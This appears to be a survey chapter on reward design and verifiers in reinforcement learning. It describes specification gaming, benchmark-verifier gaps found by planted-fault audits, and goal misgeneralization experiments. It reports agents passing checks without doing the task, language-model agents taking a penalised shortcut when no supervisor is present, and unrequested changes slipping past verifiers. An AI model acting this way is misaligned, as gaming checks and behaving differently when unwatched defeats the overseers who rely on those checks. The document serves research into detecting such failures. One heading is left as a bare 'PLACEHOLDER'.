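An experiment by Abel and colleagues illustrates how a reward at the end can favour the right outcome without capturing how careful the person wanted the agent to be. They used a four-by-three grid with a goal tile, a fire tile and a wall, where the agent's moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The usual reward gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the fire and nothing elsewhere. The designers wanted one of two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire and instead wait for a sideways slip to carry the agent past it. An algorithm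 used these two policies to calculate a reward for every tile. Agents trained on the calculated reward quickly learned one of the two policies, while those trained on the usual reward settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison slightly favours the calculated reward because the algorithm started with the acceptable policies, and a designer who could write those down would have little need to train an agent.

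Judging a whole run as a pass or a fail can also lose distinctions between policies. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for conditions on whole runs, such as "the agent eventually reaches A". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that it can produce some rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot. But when the policies and the environment are deterministic, it can only divide policies into two classes, so it cannot rank good, acceptable and bad policies in that order. A plain final-state check has the same limitation.

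### Recording more in the state

One could reply that these problems come from an incomplete description of the state. If the state recorded everything that had happened so far, different runs would always end in different states. Every set of runs would then correspond to a set of final states, so some goal set G would match the intended task exactly.

This is mathematically correct, but a richer state changes the reward only if the goal condition uses the extra information. The simulator's state already includes the vase, for example, but the condition "the agent is carrying something red" is true whether the vase is whole or broken, so the direct route still receives a reward of 0.8875.

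Similarly, in the sleeper's room example, suppose the programmer adds a flag to the state that switches on when the agent enters the room. The two runs now end in different states, but both states satisfy the old condition, so the rewards don't change. The flag affects the reward only once the programmer changes the condition to "the agent is carrying something red and the flag is off". In the junction example, too, recording the first turn makes the task expressible if the reward for the second turn depends on that record.

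So the reply moves the difficulty from the state to the goal condition. The programmer has to think of the sleeper to write the rule about the sleeper's room, and a full history does not help with that. Somebody still has to work out which histories are acceptable, and with seven actions there are 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, possible sequences of eight actions. Abel and colleagues cite the growth in the number of histories as one reason to doubt that rewards based on the full history are reasonable to learn from.

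A short record is more practical. One flag is enough for the sleeper's room. *Reward machines* build on this idea by keeping track of a few such facts and setting the reward accordingly. The agent's policy also needs access to the flag, or a memory from which to reconstruct it. Otherwise the same view of the corridor could lead to a reward one time and nothing another, for no reason the agent could see.

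Even a complete record of an episode covers only what happened before it ended. If the person wants the agent to keep holding the red key, but the episode ends when the agent picks it up, the record can't show whether the agent would have dropped the key on the next step. The designer can find out only by letting the episode continue.

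## Ways to pass the check without doing the task

An agent can produce a false pass by accident, for example by bumping into a vase once on its way to the red key. If the damaging route earns at least as much reward as the careful one, training can turn the accident into a habit. A *shortcut* is behaviour that passes the check by a route the designer did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues use a wider term, *specification gaming*, for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples. They warn that the problem can grow as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would have missed.

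### Trying every object until one pays

In BabyAI's PickupDist, lifting the wrong object only uses up steps, so an agent can earn most of the reward without using the instruction. Suppose a room holds four objects, and only one matches the instruction. Reaching and lifting an object takes 6 steps, and dropping it takes one more. With a limit of 64 steps, an agent that follows the instruction earns about 0.92. An agent that lifts the objects in random order needs 2.5 attempts on average, or 16.5 steps, and earns about 0.77.

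An agent that uses the sentence still earns a larger speed bonus, so with long training it should eventually learn to do so. But learning what the words mean adds only 0.15, compared with 0.77 for learning to lift things at all.

If lifting the wrong object ends the episode with zero reward, as in MiniGrid's Fetch, the agent that ignores the sentence gets one guess and an average reward of about 0.23. For "go to" instructions, where the agent lifts nothing, a "done" action can limit it to one guess in the same way. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) uses a BabyAI level in which performing "done" in front of anything but the right object ends the episode with zero reward. Spilsbury and Ilin explain that this rules out the trivial solution of ignoring the instruction and visiting every object. Their agents learned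 by copying an expert, so the rule was a precaution, not a response to an agent that had found the loophole.

Neither rule helps if the policy can infer the goal from the scene alone. LIBERO-Object is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts a named grocery item into a basket, and each scene normally has the same target item every time. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scenes but changed the instruction to name another item within reach. Across four robot policies, the arm went for the original item in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that another policy still succeeded on LIBERO-Object 97% to 100% of the time when given gibberish instructions. On a set of tasks where only the instruction identified the goal, a policy of the same type succeeded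 10% of the time with unreadable instructions.

These policies did not learn from a final-state reward, but a final-state check would have passed them as long as each scene kept its usual instruction. A second measurement can expose the problem. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) records whether the robot holds the instructed object at the end and, separately, whether it grasped anything at any point. A large difference between the two rates suggests that the robot can grasp but often picks the wrong target.

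A check that identifies the right object doesn't reward acting on the wrong one, but training on it may not reduce that mistake. In *CriticHack* (2026), training on a simulator's completion check for a drawer task raised success and left wrong-object failures unchanged, whereas training on a learned visual reward raised both success and wrong-object failures.

### Passing for a moment

A check that gives a reward as soon as its condition is met treats a brief result the same as a lasting one. The condition may also require very little of the intended task. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses the success condition as the main reward for several grasping tasks. For a bottle, the condition is a height of at least 0.25 metres. This does not require a grip, so a bottle tossed to that height would briefly satisfy it, although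 small penalties on fast and abrupt movements make throwing less rewarding.

The same looseness can affect reported success rates. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), an evaluation run counts as successful if the condition holds at any time step, so briefly lifting an object is enough. This rule is used only to measure performance, not for training. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), human evaluators watch the video and count a run as successful only if the goal state stays stable for at least three seconds. A robot that lifts a cup and drops it a second later would succeed under the first rule and fail under the second. The three-second requirement excludes results that collapse at once, but it doesn't establish how long the person wanted the result to last.

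### Moving the wrong thing

An agent may also be able to change the property that the check measures without taking the action that normally changes it. In the grid world, for example, it could paint the blue box red. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego task in which the agent had to stack a red block on a blue one. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. It flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

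A better condition would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These requirements are easy to overlook until someone sees the flipped block.

When a condition relates two objects, the agent can satisfy it by moving either one. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated two-armed robot. In one task, the robot is instructed to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the check uses only the final positions of the can and the pot. Some policies left the can where it was and pushed the pot towards it. Like the red-object example, this case combines a language instruction, a programmed check of the final state and reinforcement learning, and nobody introduced the shortcut deliberately.

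The training method, GRPO, runs the policy several times on the same scene and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. Suppose two runs out of eight pass the check, one by lifting the can and one by shoving the pot. The average reward is 0.25 and both passing runs score 0.75 above it, so training reinforces the shove as strongly as the lift.

Deng and colleagues counted a shove whenever a successful run moved the pot by at least 10 centimetres. They trained each method five times:

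| Training method | Shoves among successful simulated runs | Shoves on a real robot | Proper placements on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the pass-or-fail reward | 0.7% to 7.0% | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP, which also learns from the policy's own uncertainty when every run in a group has the same outcome | 0.6% to 20.0% | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| GRPO with a small bonus for avoiding forceful contact with other objects | 0.6% to 1.3% | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

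With the same check and the same method, one training run produced almost no shoves and another produced many, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a check is sound. The trials on the real robot are too few to rank the methods reliably.

The shove seems to have begun as a mistake. When the can was to the left of the pot, the robot should have used its left arm, but it sometimes repeated a right-arm movement and hit the pot on the way. In simulation, the blow moved the pot unrealistically far, sometimes far enough to pass the check. On the real robot, the same blow moved the pot much less, so behaviour that had passed in simulation often failed.

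Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) had already found a different shortcut on the same task in *SimpleVLA-RL*. They started from demonstrations in which the robot always grasped the can, moved it and put it down, but after reinforcement learning the robot pushed the can straight to the pot. They call this a "pushcut" and describe it as a more efficient solution, which the robot could discover because pushing and grasping earned the same reward. Training raised success on the task from 28.1% to 61.2%, but these figures count pushes and lifts together.

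Whether the push is acceptable depends on the request. Someone who only wants the can beside the pot may prefer it, but it does not satisfy a request to lift the can. The count of shoves also misses some failures to follow the request, because a robot can ignore the word "lift" and push the can without moving the pot 10 centimetres. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from AlphaGo's Move 37 to the flipped block, and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell good solutions from bad ones.

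### Fooling the camera or the simulator

BabyAI's verifier reads the simulator's memory, so the agent cannot mislead it by changing how things look. Outside a simulator, a check has to rely on a sensor or a human observer. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object, and their judgements supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the hand had grasped the object. A program that judged the final state from the same camera image could make the same error.

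Shortcuts can also exploit errors in the simulator. A simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs are part of a more general problem, that designers make assumptions about the world without noticing them. For example, a real traffic-routing system might exploit a software flaw that its designers did not know about. Shoving the pot also exploited a simulator error, because it depended on exaggerated contact forces.

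An agent with access to the program, data or people that determine its reward might also tamper with the check, which is a different problem from exploiting an intact one.

Only some of these cases are direct evidence about final-state checks:

| Case | What earned the reward | Was it a final-state check? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in Coast Runners | Hitting green blocks along the track | No, it rewarded steps along the way |
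| Flipped Lego block | Height of the red block's bottom face | Partly: it depended only on the state, but it measured an amount instead of giving a pass or fail |
| Hand in front of the camera | Human judgements of the robot's behaviour | No |
| Shoved pot and pushed can | Final positions of the can and the pot | Yes |

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

To measure how far a shortcut departs from the intended task, researchers need a second score that the agent does not receive. Leike and colleagues included one in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments released in 2017. In five of them, the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, differs from a *hidden reward* that represents what the designer wanted. The other four test whether an agent copes with difficulties such as a changed layout, and their observed and hidden rewards are the same.

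Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the environments into text and tested four language models from 2025. At each step, the model received a grid of characters, its own symbol, the four possible moves and its last few observations and actions. The prompt gave no goal and did not explain the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps in each environment. The average scores in the five environments with a hidden reward were:

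| Environment (observed / hidden) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
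| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered, and three of the models had much higher observed rewards than hidden rewards.

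Sokoban is closest to the vase example. The agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. Some pushes are irreversible, and only the hidden reward takes this into account. Every model's hidden score was between 6.4 and 9.5 points below its observed score. Çağatan and Zhao do not treat this as a large gap, but a final-state check would miss this kind of loss.

Boat Race rewards an agent for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The reward and the hidden score use different scales here, so the difference is clearest in the hidden score, which was almost four times as high for Qwen3-235B-Thinking as for GPT-5-mini.

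An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile may switch the agent off, and the agent should not avoid or disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

These results show that the models' default behavior often suited the observed reward better than the hidden one. They do not show that the models were pursuing the observed reward, since the prompts did not mention it. Missing instructions explain part of this mismatch. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 of the model that had worked out the task without being told.

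The training experiments are more informative about reward. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The approximate results for the two larger models were:

| Environment and model | Observed reward, before and after | Hidden reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
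| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

The later figures in the first row come from two of the three training runs, because the third stalled. The runs with the largest model stopped before training had fully converged.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training on the observed reward fails to improve the hidden one, but the hidden reward rose in every row of their figures for these models. The untrained models could hardly do the tasks, and both scores improve when a model learns to reach the goal. Still, a gap of about 15 to 22 points opened between the two scores, which had started close together.

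They attribute the gap to poor exploration. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces, and the models went directly to the nearest reward. More detailed credit for individual steps did not help, nor did prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history or a mild bonus for varied output. A stronger bonus made the output incoherent.

Better exploration might not have closed the gap, though. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 points of observed reward by completing laps, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping on and off one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the short route earns more observed reward than the safe one when no supervisor is present. Even a model that had explored every route would have had little or no reason to behave as the designer wanted, so the reward needs to change.

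### Doing the task and something else as well

An agent can also complete the task and make a change that nobody requested. Abrich tested whether two widely used verifiers, those in AppWorld and WorkArena, would detect such changes. In AppWorld, an agent calls functions to operate simulated everyday apps, such as payment and music services. In WorkArena, it uses a web browser to do office tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace software platform.

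The AppWorld and WorkArena verifiers also supply training rewards. CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit each train on 90 AppWorld tasks and calculate their rewards from the verifier's tests. Another project trains on 24 WorkArena tasks, including the four forms in Abrich's audit.

The audit adapts *mutation testing*, in which programmers plant faults in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. Here the planted faults go into a correct run, and the verifier plays the part of the tests:

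1. Run the benchmark's own solution and confirm that it passes.
2. Make one change by hand: leave out some of the work, enter a wrong value, or add something unrequested.
3. Carry out the edited run from a fresh start, using only the actions an agent could take.
4. Inspect the resulting data separately, and then ask the verifier for its verdict.

Abrich counted a false pass only when the separate inspection confirmed the unwanted effect. This matters because repeating an action doesn't always change anything. For example, liking a song twice didn't add a second record.

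| Planted change | AppWorld | WorkArena, checked once after submission |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 runs, all rejected | 93 runs: 84 rejected, 9 harmless passes |
| Unrequested change | 48 runs: 9 rejected, 33 passes with no confirmed effect, 6 false passes | 36 runs, all false passes |
| Correct run for a task that differs in one detail | 43 runs, all rejected | 75 runs, all rejected |

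The 9 harmless passes came from runs that skipped a field whose default value was already correct. So none of the planted omissions or wrong values produced a false pass, and every confirmed false pass involved an unrequested change.

The 48 AppWorld tasks come from 16 templates, with three versions of each, and the 6 false passes are all the versions of two of them. In one template, the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid for a work dinner. The correct run in Abrich's example sends three requests, and the edited run sends the last one twice. The tests put the requests into a lookup table keyed by receiver, so the duplicate goes into the same entry as the original. The other template adds songs to a queue, and its tests compare the songs as a set, which ignores repetition.

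Adding one *count assertion* to each template's tests fixed both. One template's tests now also required exactly one new request for each coworker who owed money, and the other's required the queue to have grown by exactly the right number of songs. The new tests rejected all 6 duplicates and accepted all 6 correct runs. Abrich also tried them on 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests, and they rejected none. However, one of those agents had also started playing music without being asked, and the new tests still passed it because the added assertion only counts songs in the queue.

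To catch unrequested changes, WorkArena runs a script in the web page that sets a warning flag if a field outside the task changes. The verifier gives no reward if it finds the flag, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually removes the flag. In each edited run, Abrich filled in one extra field, submitted the form and then called the verifier. The verifier passed all 36 edited runs that finished with valid evidence. Another 48 planned comparisons were unusable, either because the form's serial number changed between runs or because the extra field could not accept input.

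Checking after every action closes part of this gap. BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, does check after every step, though a step may include both filling in a field and submitting the form. When Abrich called the verifier after each field, the result depended on the type of field and the order:

| Extra field | Result when checked after each field |
|---|---|
| Any type, filled first | No reward in all 12 runs |
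| Drop-down menu, filled last | No reward in all 4 runs |
| Text or link to another record, filled last | Full reward in all 8 runs |

The likely explanation is that a drop-down menu reports a change as soon as someone chooses an option, whereas a text field reports it only when the user moves elsewhere. If the text field is last, the user leaves it by clicking to submit the form, and the flag is gone before the verifier can read it. A modified verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

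### What the counts can support

Abrich warns that these figures are not estimates of how often verifiers fail. Abrich read the verifiers' code before writing the edits, so the edits targeted likely weaknesses. Different versions of a template also nearly always received the same verdict, so for AppWorld, counting templates is more useful than counting tasks. Repeating the last action changed the data in 5 of the 16 templates, and the tests accepted the duplicate in 2 of those 5. The 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two forms.

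The audit also involved no training, so it does not show that an agent would learn to exploit either gap. There is some evidence that agents make the mistake by themselves. Among 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same request, and 6 of those left two identical new requests in the database. All 29 failed, however, 9 of them on tests that included a count like the one Abrich added. These runs were also on different tasks from those with the faulty tests.

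Other 2026 audits summarized by Abrich suggest that the pattern extends beyond these two benchmarks, though to varying degrees. Sun altered the final states of correct runs in three benchmarks for software agents, and the benchmarks' evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes. The ten they accepted were all unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. According to a bug report based on reading WorkArena's code, the benchmark's check for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records.

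Some audits look for runs that pass without doing the task at all. Zhong and colleagues found that strong models given only the task description could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks for command-line agents, or about 16%. BenchJack, an automated auditing system, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving their tasks. Both audits deliberately looked for exploits, so their results do not show how often an ordinary agent would use one.

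AppWorld's released results held up better in an audit by Gao and Zhou, who found the saved evidence consistent with all 220 successes in their sample. But they did not check whether those runs had also changed anything outside the task.

One response is to write down what each action may and may not change. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, wrote such contracts for the tools that agents use in four benchmarks. They also planted faults in a small test system, without choosing them to match the contracts, and their checker missed 225 of the 229 that changed the system's behaviour. In 119 cases no clause covered the fault, in 86 a clause existed but the tests never triggered the problem, and in 20 the checker crashed. The exact proportion is a poor guide to real benchmarks because the test system was so simple, but the 86 cases show that a rule against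 an unwanted change only helps if the tests produce a situation in which it applies.

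## Learning the wrong goal from a correct check

Even if a check is correct on every training run, the agent may learn to pursue something that coincided with the goal condition in training but differs from it elsewhere. This is *goal misidentification*, which most papers call *goal misgeneralization*. Unlike an agent that takes a shortcut, which still collects its reward, an agent with a misidentified goal may stop earning reward as soon as the scene changes.

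### Why more reward does not help

In the earlier example, the only red object in each training room is also the only ball. If the programmer had mistakenly written "the agent is carrying a ball" instead of checking for something red, every run would have earned the same reward. With the same starting network and the same random numbers, training would have produced the same agent.

Let g and h be any two conditions on the state such that g(s) = h(s) for every state s that the agent reaches in training. Rewards based on g and h are then equal at every step, and no other input to the learning algorithm depends on which condition is used. Training therefore cannot distinguish g from h, and more episodes will not change this unless the agent reaches a state where the two conditions differ.

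One room with a red key and a blue ball is enough to separate the candidates:

| Condition | Training room: lifts the red ball | New room: lifts the red key | New room: lifts the blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying something red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carrying a ball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carrying a red ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the red ball had also started every episode in the left half of the room, three properties would coincide, and all seven ways to combine them would earn the same reward.

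Training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even if that goal and the true one occasionally diverge in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a scene *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the true one. Suppose 1% of training rooms are distinguishing and a successful fetch earns 0.92. An agent that always fetches the red thing, as intended, averages 0.92, while one that always fetches the ball averages about 0.911. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either agent.

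Their first theorem generalizes this. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the share of distinguishing scenes is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, then at least one policy counts as well-trained but pursues the wrong goal after deployment. Whether training will find such a policy is outside the theorem's scope and depends on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on some solutions before others.

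### Yellow gems and red lines

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent passes enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

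A second experiment is closer to the red-object room. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The researchers then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it could reach the gem only by going through the line. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an earlier version in which the agent also chose by colour. After training on a yellow gem, it chose a yellow star over a red gem.

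Choosing the gem is a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. The training reward is compatible with both goals.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes to investigate why agents favoured colour over shape. They first found a weakness in the original experiment. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which erased the line completely in about half of the levels they sampled, but the gem in only about 20%. So in many trials the agent could not have chosen the red line on sight.

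They built simpler mazes, all five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. Because an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, they counted choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference.

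| Choice in the test maze | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object |

The proposed explanation is that the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using red, green or both. A green line looks just like the training target to an agent that relies on the green grid, while only the gem is bright to an agent that relies on the red grid. The reward doesn't favour either grid, and agents trained with different seeds came to rely on different ones. Shape probably played some part too, because the yellow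 gem is as bright as the green line in the green grid, yet many agents chose the line.

The background textures were not equally bright in all three colours, which might have favoured one grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line on black, so a preference for green over red should predict a preference for the yellow gem over the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

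That relationship is substantial but leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned about shape and also had a bias toward green. The explanation also fits poorly with the results from another 100 agents, which trained on a red line against black, where only the red grid carried any information. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, but when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The yellow line is identical to the training line in the red grid, so it is unclear why so many agents chose the gem, and the researchers have no explanation either.

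They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is bright in all three grids, and searched 11 different tests for outliers. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A strong preference across 1,000 mazes is hard to dismiss as chance, although a search through that many measurements will turn up some oddities, and the researchers dismiss one of their finds as a statistical artefact. A designer who tested a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed the one that preferred the gem, and could not assume that retraining with a new seed would give an agent with the same goal.

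### How the credit gets divided

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal object and others with two in succession. They then recorded each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects. In these mazes, shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did. A cross was the most influential feature and black was the least.

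The choices were also fairly consistent. Each object was given a single score, like a chess player's rating. For about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward never depended on a choice between two such objects.

Brown and Young's model of these preferences shows what reward does and does not determine. An object's value to the agent is

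v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features as zeros and ones, w holds ten numbers that change during training, and S describes how readily each feature gains value. Training on a goal object raises its value towards a fixed level, 1/τ. For a red ball, this gives one equation with two unknowns:

v(red) + v(ball) = 1/τ

The reward determines the features' total value but not how that total is divided among them. In the simplest case, where all values start at zero and features don't affect one another, each feature's share in the model is proportional to the square of its salience, or how readily it gains value. If "ball" has salience 2 and "red" has salience 1, "ball" gets four fifths of the value. In the room with a red key and a blue ball, the agent will then usually go for the ball.

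Earlier training also affects how an agent divides value among a goal's features. Features of an agent's first goal kept some of their value after it trained on a second goal without them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new one gained less than it otherwise would have. An agent that had practised fetching balls of every colour might therefore learn to place little value on the colour red during later training on red balls.

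The model predicted agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, even when they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two. However, they trained each agent with a single seed. The seed mattered a lot in the yellow-line experiments, so the model is better evidence about general tendencies than about what any one agent will do.

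### What the instruction changes

An agent that starts without any English has to learn the words in its instructions from the same rewards that teach it the task. An instruction may therefore not tell the agent which property matters, even though "red" and "ball" are different words. If "red" only ever appears when the target is a red ball, the agent could take the word to mean either the color or the shape.

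An agent may be able to pass the check without using the instruction. BabyAI's simplest level, GoToObj, puts one object in an empty room, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent can solve it without understanding language. By their list of required skills, four of the 19 levels can be solved this way. One of these, GoToRedBall, adds distracting objects, but the target is always a red ball. The agent has to use the instruction only when both the objects and the instruction vary, as in GoToLocal. The robot policies that kept reaching for the usual grocery item after the instruction changed had a similar weakness, although they did not learn from a final-state reward.

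Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tested directly how an agent interprets an ambiguous word. They borrowed the method from experiments with children and used one-word instructions in a room with two objects, much as Hermann and colleagues had done. The made-up word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and neither black things nor pencils appeared with any other word. In the test, the agent heard "dax" and had to choose between, say, a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on the other words it had learned:

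| Other words taught | How the agent interpreted "dax" |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words, no shape words | Strongly by colour |
| 8 colour words, 8 shape words | By colour |
| 20 shape words, no colour words | By shape |

The agent's preference for colour after balanced training may arise because every pixel contains colour, while the agent has to work out shape. Earlier research had found a shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hill and colleagues attribute this bias to the labels, far more of which name shapes than colours. The other words in the vocabulary can therefore affect whether an agent told to pick up a red object learns to look for red things or for balls, even if those words never change a reward for that instruction.

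Prior knowledge of English should help an agent built on a language model interpret "red" correctly, but it does not guarantee this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns. Each example included questions about the unknown values, followed by the answer. Given 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?", despite the prompt's instruction to answer once all the values were known. The instruction did not override the pattern, present in every example, of asking at least one question first. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and current models are much stronger.

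Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, describe a related problem that arises with large numbers of instructions, which they call *task ambiguity*. In a small grid world with ten possible destinations, they used arbitrary numbers as instructions and assigned each one to a destination without telling the agent which. The agent learned from 1,024 stored random runs. With fewer than 16 instructions it usually reached the right place, but its success fell sharply as the number of instructions grew towards 512. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem. There was much less data for each instruction, with an average of 64 runs at 16 instructions and only two at 512.

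Their analysis shows how this differs from the red-ball coincidence. Two instructions count as different tasks if the rewards an agent can expect under them differ, on average, by at least δ. To tell M tasks apart with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

n ≥ C log(3M²/η) / δ²

samples, where C is a constant. The number of tasks matters little because it is inside the logarithm, but halving δ quadruples the requirement. Carried over to two interpretations of one instruction, a perfect coincidence means δ = 0, and the formula then gives no finite number of samples. More data of the same kind cures a shortage of examples but cannot break a coincidence.

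DAIL makes better use of limited data by learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, and by training the network to match each run with its instruction. On BabyAI instructions held out of training, it succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the best alternative. The largest gain was on "put next to" instructions, where success rose from 27.6% to 49.1%. In ALFRED, a simulated household, it reached 56.8% on the validation set, compared with 52.0% for the next best method. These success rates don't show what the agents pursued when they failed.

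### Is this different from a faulty reward?

Shah and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is distinct from specification gaming, which they say starts with a flaw in the written objective. In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback is correct but consistent with several goals.

Their clearest example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then substituted a partner that went the wrong way. The agent kept following despite repeated penalties, even though its observations included the rewards it had received, and it scored far below random movement. The example also suggests a practical test, which Langosco and colleagues state explicitly, for telling a misidentified goal from an exploited reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores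 well on that reward, while an agent with a misidentified goal scores badly on it.

One objection is that the designer chose the training scenes as well as the reward, and should answer for both. *["Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures]* PLACEHOLDER

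## Checks that are learned instead of programmed

A designer who cannot write a rule for a word may still be able to collect examples of it. A *learned check* is a model trained on examples to judge whether a state satisfies an instruction. It replaces the programmed condition in the reward, and its mistakes depend on the examples and on how the model generalizes from them.

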